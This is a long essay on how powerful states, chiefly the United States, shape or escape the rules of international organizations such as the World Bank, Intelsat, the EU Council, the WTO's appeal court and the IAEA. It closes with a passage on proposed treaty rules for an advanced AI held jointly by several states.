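Distortion was easiest where a judgement could be defended either way. The Chinese law on secured loans suited the ranking team because experts disagreed about it, and a borderline debt rating or an adjustment to a forecast is similarly open to dispute. At the World Bank, the executives who were seeking China's support could also see the draft rankings and order changes. *Doing Business* had few written procedures, so employees who objected often could not point to a rule that the changes broke. Paul Romer, the economist who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already warned how easily the rankings could be manipulated.

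Outside researchers can check forecasts against the actual figures once those arrive, and they can check debt ratings against the public limits. Neither check was possible for the ranking. China's published position matched the previous year's, and outsiders could not tell from it that the draft had put the country seven places lower.

The ranking scandal came out through employees, who reported the problem almost three years after the China changes, once Djankov had left the Bank. He had told a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out who complained. Staff on short contracts feared losing their jobs and, in some cases, their right to live in the United States.

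The lawyers could check what people told them against emails and door records only because the Bank had hired them and given them access. The Bank's practice of wiping phones when employees left or changed devices may still have destroyed evidence.

Machen and colleagues recommended written methods, independent audits and keeping draft rankings within the team until they were final. They also suggested giving outside researchers the underlying data after publication. Sharing the data might have exposed the shorter compliance times credited to Saudi Arabia, but probably not the extra credit for China's lending law, which looked defensible on its own. A public record of every change between draft and publication, with the reason for it, would have been more likely to reveal the change to China's score. The IPCC does this in part, since its authors must list any changes they make to the chapters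 to match the approved summary.

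## Which voting rules have limited the strongest member?

Audits and published methods can protect what an organization publishes, but voting rules determine who can force or block a decision. At the IMF, the largest decisions require 85 percent of the vote, which lets the United States block them alone. Governments have written other voting rules under which no single member can do this, however much money it contributes.

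### Majorities of donors and recipients

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under its original text, a vote to tighten the controls needed two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. The consumption requirement favoured rich countries, which used most of the chemicals. China and India stayed out and asked for money to pay for substitutes.

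In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to provide that money and dropped the consumption test. If consensus fails, a decision now needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. This double-majority rule also applies on the fund's executive committee, which has seven members from each group. The United States at first resisted the new fund but gave way a few weeks before the parties met.

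The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, began in 1991 as a pilot scheme under the World Bank. Developing countries wanted equal votes, as in the UN General Assembly, and donors wanted votes in proportion to money. The 1994 founding document combines the two. A contested decision needs the support of 60 percent of the participating countries, and those in favour must also have given 60 percent of the contributions. No donor has given more than 40 percent of the money, the share it would need to block a decision alone.

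The Global Fund, set up in 2002 to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has ten voting seats for donor governments, companies and foundations, and ten for developing-country governments, charities and people affected by the diseases. Without consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each group, or seven votes in each when everyone attends. The United States has supplied about a third of the money but holds only one of the 20 seats, which gives it 5 percent of the voting power on the Banzhaf index.

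These thresholds stop any one donor from deciding alone, but donors can still act outside the vote. The Global Environment Facility depends on new contributions every four years, and donors attach policy demands when they negotiate them. The United States used these negotiations to press for a formula that would send more money to well-governed countries, and the governing council adopted one in 2005. The formula relied partly on World Bank staff's ratings of governments, so any favouritism in those ratings could influence the Facility's grants.

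To find out whether grants follow donors' politics, researchers would need to test these funds as they tested the IMF, for example by checking whether countries receive more while they sit on the Security Council. The voting rules can't answer that question, and the voting records help little because all three bodies try to decide by consensus. Unless such a test supports it, the claim that these funds resist their largest donors is based on how the funds are designed rather than on measured outcomes.

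### States and population in the European Union

When the EU's Council of ministers decides by qualified majority, a proposal from the European Commission needs the support of 55 percent of the member states (15 of the current 27), which must together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Large countries wanted votes that reflected their size, and small ones feared that a few large countries would run the Union. The rule replaced negotiated weights, which gave Germany the same number of votes as France, Italy and Britain despite its larger population. Poland, which had done well under the old weights, proposed votes based on the square root of population, an idea that goes back to Lionel Penrose's work on voting power, but the other governments refused.

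Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the EU's population, enough to block any proposal if only population counted. The treaty prevents this by requiring at least four states to block a proposal on population grounds. The rules also protect the smallest states, since any 13 states can defeat a proposal, even if together they have only a tenth of the population.

The Council's voting rule has forced Germany to find partners, but Germany still influences decisions. In March 2023 the Council was about to approve a ban on new cars that emit carbon dioxide from 2035, which Germany had earlier supported. Germany, Italy, Poland and Bulgaria then withheld their support, which was enough to block the law. The law passed after the Commission promised Germany a route for cars that run only on carbon-neutral fuels. Germany could not have blocked the law alone, but it won a concession that a small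 state with the same objection would probably not have received.

EU governments kept unanimity for most foreign policy and for taxation. In those areas every state has a veto.

### Intelsat from 1964 to 1971

The best-documented case of a dominant member giving up its veto is Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Nineteen countries negotiated its founding agreement in 1964. Under the text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. The United States had 61.0 percent, fifteen European countries together had 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent.

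Intelsat's members based their quotas on forecasts of telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that long-distance domestic calls also counted. This raised the American share because of traffic with places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

New members could take no more than 17 percent in total, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent at the start and at least 50.5 percent afterwards. The treaty's starting figure of 61.0 percent must be right, because a 17 percent cut reduces 61.0 to 50.6 but would have reduced 60.1 to 49.9 and ended the American majority.

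On ordinary questions a simple majority was enough, so the United States could decide alone. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, the type of satellite, large contracts and launches, required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's total by at least 12.5. The list also included the fee paid to Comsat, the private American company that managed the system and represented the United States. The United States held 61 votes at the start, so these matters needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so they could not pass anything on the list without the United States. The United States also needed some European support, because its votes and those of Canada, Australia and Japan came to only 69.5.

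If a dispute over the first satellites lasted more than sixty days, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5. That lowered the threshold to 69.5, exactly the combined total of the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to Europe. A united Europe could delay a decision for two months but not stop it. As more countries joined, the founders' quotas shrank while the margin stayed at 8.5, so the United States soon needed at least one supporter beyond those three.

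These rules stopped the United States from settling the listed matters alone, but they did not make Intelsat independent of it. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American delegation, called the early organization "very much a creature of the United States". Members decided most questions unanimously, according to Forethought, but they may have agreed or simply known who would win. The United States got its way on the most important early choice, which was to use satellites in a high orbit that stay above one point on the Earth. It preferred these because they could serve poor countries with cheap ground stations.

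### Why the United States gave up its veto

The European governments accepted the 1964 terms because they had no satellites or rockets to build a rival system. In return, the United States promised a new negotiation, which began in 1969. According to Forethought, the United States knew its technical lead would shrink and was willing to give up influence later in exchange for quick agreement and control over the first decisions.

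The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in 1973, set the final rules. Votes on the Board of Governors were still based on members' use of the system, but no Governor could cast more than 40 percent of them. Any excess was divided equally among the other Governors. For example, if a member's use entitled it to 52 percent of the votes on a board of 20, the other 19 Governors would each gain about 0.6 percentage points, which would matter most to those with the fewest votes.

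A contested decision on a matter of substance could pass if at least four Governors with two-thirds of the votes approved it, or if all but three Governors did, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could block the first route by itself, but it needed three allies to block the second. On a board of 20, any 17 other Governors could therefore overrule it.

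European governments demanded that INTELSAT's largest two or three members be unable to impose or prevent a decision, according to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an internal American paper that Stephen Doyle and a colleague, Miller, drafted in November 1968. The United States had offered to limit any member to 50 percent of the votes. But it had also proposed a two-thirds majority for important matters, which would have preserved its veto as long as it held more than a third of the votes.

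The paper concluded that the United States could not get a permanent veto because European objections would be too strong. It preferred a rule that one or two members could not block a decision to a cap on votes, since the rule would let the United States use all its votes when it wanted to pass something. It predicted that the United States would lose little in practice under this rule, because on an important matter it could almost always find two other members unwilling to overrule it. In the end the United States had to accept both the cap and a stricter rule, under which even three members together could not block a decision.

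The paper had suggested trading the veto for a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager, and under the new agreement Comsat ran the system for another six years. Washburn gave another reason in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey 1985). American use of the satellites was growing more slowly than everyone else's, so the American share of the votes would have fallen anyway. Comsat's management also thought that a body with 79 members, up from 69 when the talks began, could not remain under one country's control.

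Most of the other members gained less than Intelsat's structure suggests. Its Assembly gave every government one vote but mainly made recommendations. The 1968 paper favored giving the Assembly whatever would add to its prestige, as long as the weighted board kept the real decisions.

The United States also had influence outside the voting rules, because until 1979 only it and the Soviet Union could launch satellites like Intelsat's. European governments wanted their own regional network, while the United States wanted a single system. Under the compromise, a government planning a separate system had to consult Intelsat about whether the new system would cause it serious economic harm. The US State Department interpreted this to mean that the government had to persuade two-thirds of Intelsat's Assembly that it would not. The department acknowledged that this interpretation would narrow an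 earlier American promise to launch European satellites. Assembly votes could therefore matter more to a European government that needed an American rocket than to the United States.

The negotiators also argued at length over whether to punish governments that ignored Intelsat's findings, and eventually made the findings advisory. By 1985 the American regulator had approved private competitors to Intelsat. Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead without penalty even if the other members found these competitors harmful, but he thought doing so would show contempt for the rest of the world. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables weakened Intelsat further, and its member governments privatized it in 2001.

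The cap and the two-route rule removed the formal veto. Washburn said in 1985 that the agreement had worked remarkably well without a single amendment, but he had negotiated it and was not a neutral judge. There is little evidence on how often the United States lost a vote it cared about, and the prediction that it would nearly always find two allies may have been correct.

The table compares the smallest group that could block a contested decision under each rule, assuming that every member votes.

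| Body | What a contested decision needs | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund committee | Two-thirds of 14 members, with a majority of the seven on each side | Four members from one side |
| Global Environment Facility | 60 percent of countries and 60 percent of contributions | Countries with just over 40 percent of either |
| Global Fund | Two-thirds of the ten members on each side | Four members from one side |
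| EU Council | 15 of 27 states, with 65 percent of the population | Four states with over 35 percent of the population |
| Intelsat, 1964 (listed matters) | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 | The United States alone |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | Four Governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three Governors | Four Governors with over a third of the votes |

### Rules that need a majority to stop an action

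Another way to limit a strong member is to let an action go ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand that the Convention's inspectors make a surprise "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote to stop it. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it can shield equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

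On the IAEA's board, an accused state's friends can defeat a resolution by persuading enough members to vote no. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would have 12 hours to persuade 31 governments to vote against an inspection, and an abstention would help the accuser. The United States proposed very intrusive inspections in 1984 because it feared that the Soviet Union would hide weapons at undeclared sites. But a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security interests, and the Convention does not allow such refusals.

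No member asked for a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so the voting rule has not been tested under pressure. Even with this rule, an accuser risks exposing its intelligence sources and inviting a similar demand in return, and the accused state will claim to be innocent if inspectors find nothing.

Under the clause that restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China, which opposed their return, could not veto it. The United States, Britain and France had helped design this limit on Russia and China, but it did not always serve the United States, the strongest member. When the United States tried to use the clause in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, nearly all the other Council members treated the attempt as invalid.

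A similar rule has limited the EU's largest member, Germany. In October 2024 the Commission proposed extra tariffs on electric cars from China. Germany, whose carmakers feared Chinese retaliation, voted against them. Ten states voted in favour, five voted against and 12 abstained. The votes in favour fell far short of a qualified majority, but the tariffs took effect because only a qualified majority against could have stopped the Commission. This is clearer evidence than anything in Intelsat's history that a voting rule can defeat the strongest member on a matter it cares about.

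The euro area's budget rules show how a voting rule meant to limit the strongest members can fail. In 2003 France and Germany were both breaking the limit on deficits, and they won enough support among finance ministers to suspend the proceedings against them. Governments changed the rule in 2011, so that a fine the Commission recommends now stands unless a qualified majority rejects it within ten days. But the Commission has to recommend the fine first, so the reform moved the political pressure from the ministers to the Commission. In 2016 the Commission proposed cancelling the fines for Spain and Portugal, and the ministers agreed. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, answered "because it is France" when an interviewer asked why France had received lenient treatment.

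### What the limits cost

Rules that protect members from one another also make decisions harder. If the Global Fund's 20 members voted by tossing coins, a proposal would pass about 3 percent of the time, almost as rarely as in the Security Council, where the figure is 2.6 percent. Unlike in the Security Council, no single member can always block a proposal, since each can defeat only a little under half of the winning coalitions by leaving. The fund has to approve grants regularly, and it can do so under this rule only because its members mostly want the same thing. The rule would work poorly in an organization whose members disagree about its purpose.

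Donors can also avoid a vote they don't control by earmarking, which means giving money only for purposes they choose. The World Health Organization gives each country one vote, but compulsory dues have recently covered less than a fifth of its budget. Donors earmark most of the rest, so rich donors have a large say in what it does despite equal voting. Earmarking need not harm anyone, and some programmes would not exist without it.

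The double-majority funds differ in how they limit donors' spending through their own programs. The Multilateral Fund lets donors spend up to 20 percent of their contributions on their own projects, subject to approval. The Global Fund puts most contributions into a common pool, but in 2011 France began spending part of its pledge through its own technical assistance scheme, and it later raised the share.

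A donor can also put its money elsewhere. In 2003, President George W. Bush announced $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS but set aside only $1 billion for the Global Fund. Most of the rest went through a programme under American control. Congress also limited the United States to a third of all contributions to the Global Fund. Neither decision needed a vote by the Fund's board. The limit pushes other donors to give more, but a cut in their contributions can automatically reduce the American one.

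The strongest state may refuse to join an organization. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its council sorts members into chambers, including groups for large consumers of minerals, investors, exporters and developing countries, and a majority in any chamber can block a decision that has two-thirds support overall. In 1994 governments revised the rules, partly to attract the United States, and reserved a seat for it among the consumers, but it has never joined.

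Critics can argue that rules that limit the strongest member survive only where little is at stake, and the record fits that claim. European governments gave up their vetoes on most market rules but kept them on foreign policy. The United States gave up its Intelsat veto after the members had settled the design of the first satellites, while its armed forces had their own satellites. The Multilateral Fund has cost each donor very little compared with its national budget.

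The stakes were sometimes high. Car exports matter a great deal to Germany, and the United States made satellites part of its competition with the Soviet Union. Germany accepted its defeat on the tariffs because leaving the EU would have cost far more than the tariffs did. The United States had less reason to stay loyal to Intelsat, since it could approve competing satellites and remain a member.

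## Can independent staff, experts or courts hold out against a powerful member?

Voting rules limit a powerful member only on questions that governments vote on. Governments can also leave some decisions to permanent staff, outside experts or judges who are not supposed to answer to any one government. Political scientists call this independence "insulation" or "autonomy". Two large studies support the idea that it helps, but one found that independence written into an organization's rules often does not exist in practice.

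### Who designs the organization

Governments that create an international organization often get help from the staff of an existing one. In *The Making of Global Governance*, the opening chapter of a 2014 book, the political scientist Tana Johnson argues that these staff make the new organization harder for governments to control. She took a random sample of 180 organizations and recorded how much the staff of older ones had shaped each design, from not at all to doing most of the design work. She then checked four formal means of control: whether governments dominate the funding, how often they hold oversight meetings, whether members have a veto, and whether only government officials can serve as delegates.

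In each decade since the 1950s, staff of existing organizations helped create between about 55 and 80 percent of new ones. The more they shaped a new organization's design, the weaker governments' controls over it were. *Are states losing control to IOs?* (Busby 2015), a review of the book, reports that when staff designed an organization with little or no input from governments, the likelihood of oversight meetings at least once a year fell by 46 percentage points.

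Johnson's main example is the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Two UN agencies helped to design it and pay part of its costs, so the United States cannot cut off its funding alone. In 2002 the Bush administration opposed a second term for the panel's American chair and sent diplomats abroad to campaign for an Indian economist instead. The economist won and promptly criticized American environmental policy. Johnson counts this as a failed intervention, but it partly succeeded, because the administration got rid of a chair it disliked even though it didn't get a friendlier panel.

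Johnson studies only formal controls and leaves informal pressure to later research. She expects her argument to fail on matters of national security and when a small, united group of rich states writes the rules. Those exceptions exclude the Security Council and the IAEA, and governments designed the IMF and the World Bank themselves in 1944. Her evidence therefore has little direct bearing on the four bodies where researchers have looked hardest for capture.

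Busby doubts that governments are losing control even where Johnson's argument applies. They can cut an organization's money, take their business elsewhere or replace its leaders. The United States, for example, has only one of the 20 votes on the Global Fund's board. After the fund's own audits found in 2011 that some recipients had diverted money, the board, under American pressure, created a new post of general manager to run the fund. The executive director, Michel Kazatchine, resigned, and his successor had run the American government's AIDS programme. The audits gave the board a legitimate reason to act, but Washington led the change despite its small share of the vote. Johnson (2016), in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, accepts that governments try to regain control, and points to their growing use of earmarked money.

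### Independence on paper and in practice

In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Ranjit Lall asked whether independent organizations do their jobs better. He thinks governments are a bigger cause of failure than self-interested staff, whom some scholars blame. Governments create an organization to serve a common purpose, but once it is running, events give each of them reasons to seek exceptions, and no higher authority enforces the rules against them. Lall expects powerful states to override the rules often, rather than only occasionally as Stone thought, because most organizations make policies that affect every member, including the strongest.

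Lall surveyed the heads of 53 organizations, most of them working on development, humanitarian aid, health, education or the environment. He gave each organization up to one point on each of six questions:

- Do the staff propose new policies?
- Do they draft the budget?
- Do they set the agenda for the governing body?
- Does the governing body decide by majority (one point), supermajority (half a point) or unanimity (none)?
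- What share of contributions comes from sources other than governments?
- What share of its income does the organization earn itself?

He then scored the same six points from each organization's founding documents. The two scores had a correlation of 0.35, which is not statistically significant. Differences in the written rules therefore account for about 12 percent of the differences in actual independence.

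Lall measured performance using ratings by the governments of Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which had assessed whether organizations met their goals, controlled costs and responded to the people they dealt with. Independence in practice was associated with better ratings at the 1 percent significance level in five of his six main tests. Independence on paper had no significant association with performance in any of them.

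Two UN food agencies have similar rules but give their staff different amounts of control in practice. The constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) lets its head propose policy and its members decide mostly by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates write the proposals, and members almost always insist on consensus. From 1980, rich countries withheld or delayed contributions and sometimes threatened to leave. At the World Food Programme, staff write the plans and budget. Among the 50 organizations that Britain and Australia had rated, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest rating and the FAO had the fifth-lowest.

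Lall attributes an organization's independence in practice to expertise that governments lack and to partners, such as charities and businesses, that will lobby on its behalf. But governments may also give more freedom to organizations that already perform well. Lall found signs of this in his own case studies, and his statistical correction for it depends on an assumption that cannot be proved, that technical work does not itself raise performance ratings.

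The ratings also don't measure whether an organization treats its members equally. Lall counts the World Bank as a strong performer, but other researchers have found that it gave friends of the United States easier terms. A lender can build clinics at a reasonable cost and still favour some borrowers. When his later book appeared, Lall said in the University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory* that institutions can be effective only if powerful states do not capture them. His data support a link between independence and effectiveness, but they do not measure capture.

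### Inspectors and their chiefs

In November 2002 the Security Council sent weapons inspectors back to Iraq. The IAEA investigated nuclear weapons, and a separate UN team under Hans Blix investigated chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The Bush administration said that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger and had imported aluminium tubes for centrifuges. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, ElBaradei, told the Council that the documents about the Niger uranium were not authentic and that the tubes were probably for rockets. After more than 200 inspections, his staff had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Blix was more cautious and asked for months more to work.

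The United States invaded Iraq two weeks later, without a Council vote. American search teams afterwards reached the same conclusion as the IAEA about the nuclear programme. Washington had not made the inspectors change their findings, and those findings probably made it harder for it to win over undecided Council members. But the inspectors had no authority to prevent a war, and the invasion ended their work.

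The United States had already helped remove the head of another inspectorate. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members had reappointed him without opposition in 2000. In early 2002 the United States accused him of mismanaging the organization and exceeding his authority. The organization was short of money, partly because the United States and other members had paid their dues late. Bustani believed the United States wanted him gone because he was trying to persuade Iraq to join the Convention, which would have sent the organization's inspectors there and weakened the case for war.

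A motion of no confidence failed in the organization's executive council, so the United States called a special meeting of all members. On 22 April, 48 countries voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained. Dismissal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions did not count, so it passed although slightly fewer than half the countries taking part supported it. In July 2003 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases from many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that an official whom governments can dismiss at will is not independent. The tribunal awarded Bustani compensation, but by then his successor had been in office for a year.

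In 2005 the United States tried to prevent ElBaradei from serving a third term. It argued that heads of international organizations should serve no more than two, and it was unhappy with his caution over Iran. The *Washington Post* had reported in December 2004 that American officials were listening to his calls with Iranian diplomats for material to use against him. But no rival candidate came forward, and other board members supported him. In June, after he met Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, the United States dropped its objection and the board reappointed him by consensus.

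Under the voting rules, stopping ElBaradei should have been easier than dismissing Bustani. The IAEA board appoints its head by a two-thirds majority, so if all 35 members voted, the United States needed only eleven allies to block him. Dismissing Bustani took two-thirds of the votes cast. The outcomes seem to have depended on how much other governments cared. Few had been willing to fight Washington over Bustani, but Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and wanted continuity at the IAEA. After Iraq, it was also difficult to argue that ElBaradei's judgement was poor.

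### The WTO's appeal court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had one of the strongest international courts. When a member complains that another has broken trade rules, a panel of experts rules first. Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven judges served four-year terms and heard cases in groups of three. Members can reject a ruling only if all of them agree, including the country that won, so in effect a powerful member that loses cannot block the result.

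Appointing the judges follows the opposite rule and needs every member's consent. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked all new appointments, so the number of judges fell as terms ended. Zhou's *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system* reports that the body ceased to function on 11 December 2019, because one judge remained and an appeal needed three.

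The United States disabled the WTO's appeals court without a vote to abolish it, by withholding its consent to new judges until the existing judges' terms ran out. A panel ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a court with no judges. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The WTO's legal director has counted 25 such appeals, including four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States made one in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

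The United States complains that the judges invented obligations that members had never accepted. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), a summary of a November 2026 meeting, the United States said it had previously identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. Other members had also criticized some rulings. Three-quarters of the members could in theory correct the judges by adopting a binding interpretation of the rules, but they never have, which left a government that disliked the court's reasoning with few other ways to respond. That may justify blocking a particular judge, but it is a weaker reason for stopping every appeal for seven years, including those in disputes between other countries.

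At the same meeting, Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the vacancies. The United States blocked the proposal, as it had 101 times before. Some lawyers had suggested outvoting the United States in the WTO's General Council, where the founding agreement allows votes if consensus fails. Members have not tried this, probably because each values consensus as a way to block decisions it opposes, and because the United States might leave.

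Other members created a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. According to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*, 47 members notified the WTO of it on 30 April 2020. In disputes with each other, participants promise not to appeal to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases. The arrangement uses a WTO rule that lets two parties agree to binding arbitration, so participants did not need American consent. Arbitrators drawn at random from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. Cambodia's entry in 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members, covering 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*.

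Those 62 are more than a third of the WTO's 166 members, though the European Union and its 27 states account for 28 of them. China, Japan, Britain and Brazil have joined, but the list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) does not include the United States, India, Indonesia or South Korea. By March 2026 the arrangement had settled only two appeals. In EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, the WTO's Director-General argued that its real success is the members' promise not to appeal into the void. That promise could encourage countries to settle or accept panel rulings, though nobody can count the appeals it has prevented.

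The MPIA, the substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, does not help against the United States, which disabled the original. In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on new American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 percent. The United States objected, but an objection can delay a panel only until the second request. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case, and Brazil will be unable to enforce the ruling through the WTO. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain unable to hear appeals for years.

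### Money, exit and sanctions

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In the order, he presented the exit as a response to capture by other members. He accused the WHO of failing to show independence from its members' political influence, and complained that the United States paid far more than China.

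Before it withdrew, the United States provided about 15 percent of the WHO's money. The organization cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its posts. In May 2025 the remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 percent, which replaced only part of the loss. They also adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics, with 124 countries in favour, none against and 11 abstaining. The withdrawal hurt the WHO badly, but it also left the United States without a say over the treaty. This fits Stone's argument that the threat to leave works best when a state doesn't carry it out.

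American cuts also affected the World Food Programme, Lall's example of an independent organization. The United States supplied nearly half its funding in 2024, and in 2025 the programme expected its income to fall by about 40 percent. The cuts were part of a general reduction in American foreign aid, not an attempt to change the programme's policies. They still show that an organization can control its own agenda but depend on one government for the money to carry it out.

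UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, was better prepared for a US withdrawal because the United States had already stopped paying it in 2011 and left in 2018. The United States rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. UNESCO's head said that the country now supplied about 8 percent of the agency's budget and that she planned no layoffs. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 other bodies, including the IPCC. The IPCC's design had made it difficult for the United States to control, but did nothing to prevent a US withdrawal.

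A state can also put pressure on an organization it never joined. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. The United States is not a member, so it has no vote and no dues to withhold. After the court issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, the Trump administration imposed sanctions on court officials. By the end of 2025 it had sanctioned three prosecutors and eight of the court's 18 judges. The sanctions freeze any assets in the United States and forbid Americans to provide the officials with services. One of the sanctioned judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, said he had lost his accounts with American companies and had trouble with banks in Europe.

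The judges did not give way. In December 2025 the appeals chamber rejected an Israeli challenge to the investigation, and three days later the United States sanctioned two of the judges who had voted with the majority. The members elect judges for a single nine-year term, so judges do not have to worry about reelection. But the court relies on governments to make arrests. Hungary was still a member when Netanyahu visited in April 2025, but its government did not arrest him and announced that it would leave the court.

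### What one member can switch off

The table sets out what a powerful state needed in each case.

| Target | What the powerful state needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's second term, 1996 | Its own veto | Boutros-Ghali left office |
| WTO appeal judges, 2016–19 | To withhold its consent | The court stopped hearing appeals |
| WHO funding, 2025–26 | To leave and stop paying | Deep cuts, though the work continued |
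| International Criminal Court officials, 2025 | Its own sanctions law | The judges kept ruling, with practical difficulties |
| Head of the chemical weapons body, 2002 | Two-thirds of votes cast | Members dismissed Bustani |
| Head of the IAEA, 2005 | About eleven allies on the board | Members reappointed ElBaradei |

Independence was easiest to end where it had to be renewed. Judges' terms, officials' second terms and voluntary funding all need approval or renewal, so one member whose consent or money is essential can block them by doing nothing. The WTO's 1998 agreement not to put customs duties on digital products lapsed in the same way in March 2026, when members could not agree to extend it. As with appeals, a group of members (60 by May) made a separate arrangement among themselves.

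The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, is better protected from powerful members. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its judges, the veto does not apply, and judges stay in office until their successors arrive. The United States refused to take part in the later stages of a case brought by Nicaragua, but it could not stop the court from ruling in 1986 that US support for rebels there was unlawful. It then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and it never paid compensation.

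If the WTO's judges had also stayed until members replaced them, the American refusal to approve new judges would have kept the old ones in office instead of leaving the court with none. Washington would have disliked that rule, since it objected even to judges finishing their cases after their terms expired. Governments that think a court has gone wrong also have a fair complaint if they can never change its judges. One compromise would keep judges in office by default but let a large majority replace them. Bustani's dismissal shows that this protection can be weak, because a minority of members can remove an official if enough others abstain.

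## What rules have been proposed for an advanced AI held by several states?

No group of states yet controls an advanced AI jointly, but researchers and company heads have proposed several ways to do it. The proposals differ on whether the organization would inspect AI or own it. An inspectorate would check systems that companies or governments build and keep, much as the IAEA checks reactors that belong to others. A joint project would build the system itself, hold the model weights and decide who may use it. A member that captured a joint project would control the AI, while one that captured an inspectorate could win lenient treatment for itself or harsh findings against a rival.

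### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, sets out the most detailed plan for joint ownership and ends with a draft treaty. He models the plan on the early Intelsat, in which the United States held most of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. MacAskill calls it work in progress, from a line of research he does not expect to continue, and says the specifics are almost certainly wrong. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, whatever their expertise. Such a system could be used as a shared superhuman advisor.

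The plan has nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, another essential supplier, to make it more likely that China will join. China could buy a stake but not become a founder, because he presumes the United States would not accept it as one. He concedes that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population.

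The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Members would agree not to train any model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approved it and could check that the model would not automate AI research. Countries outside the project that accepted the same limit would be "in good standing" and would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI products.

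Votes would be proportional to ownership shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10 percent, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes:

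- which company gets the contract
- limits on the values that developers train into the AI, for example to stop it being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join
- amendments to the treaty

All other decisions are ordinary ones. The list does not cover how members may use a model inside the project before its release, which would matter a great deal for an advisor.

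### Working out the votes

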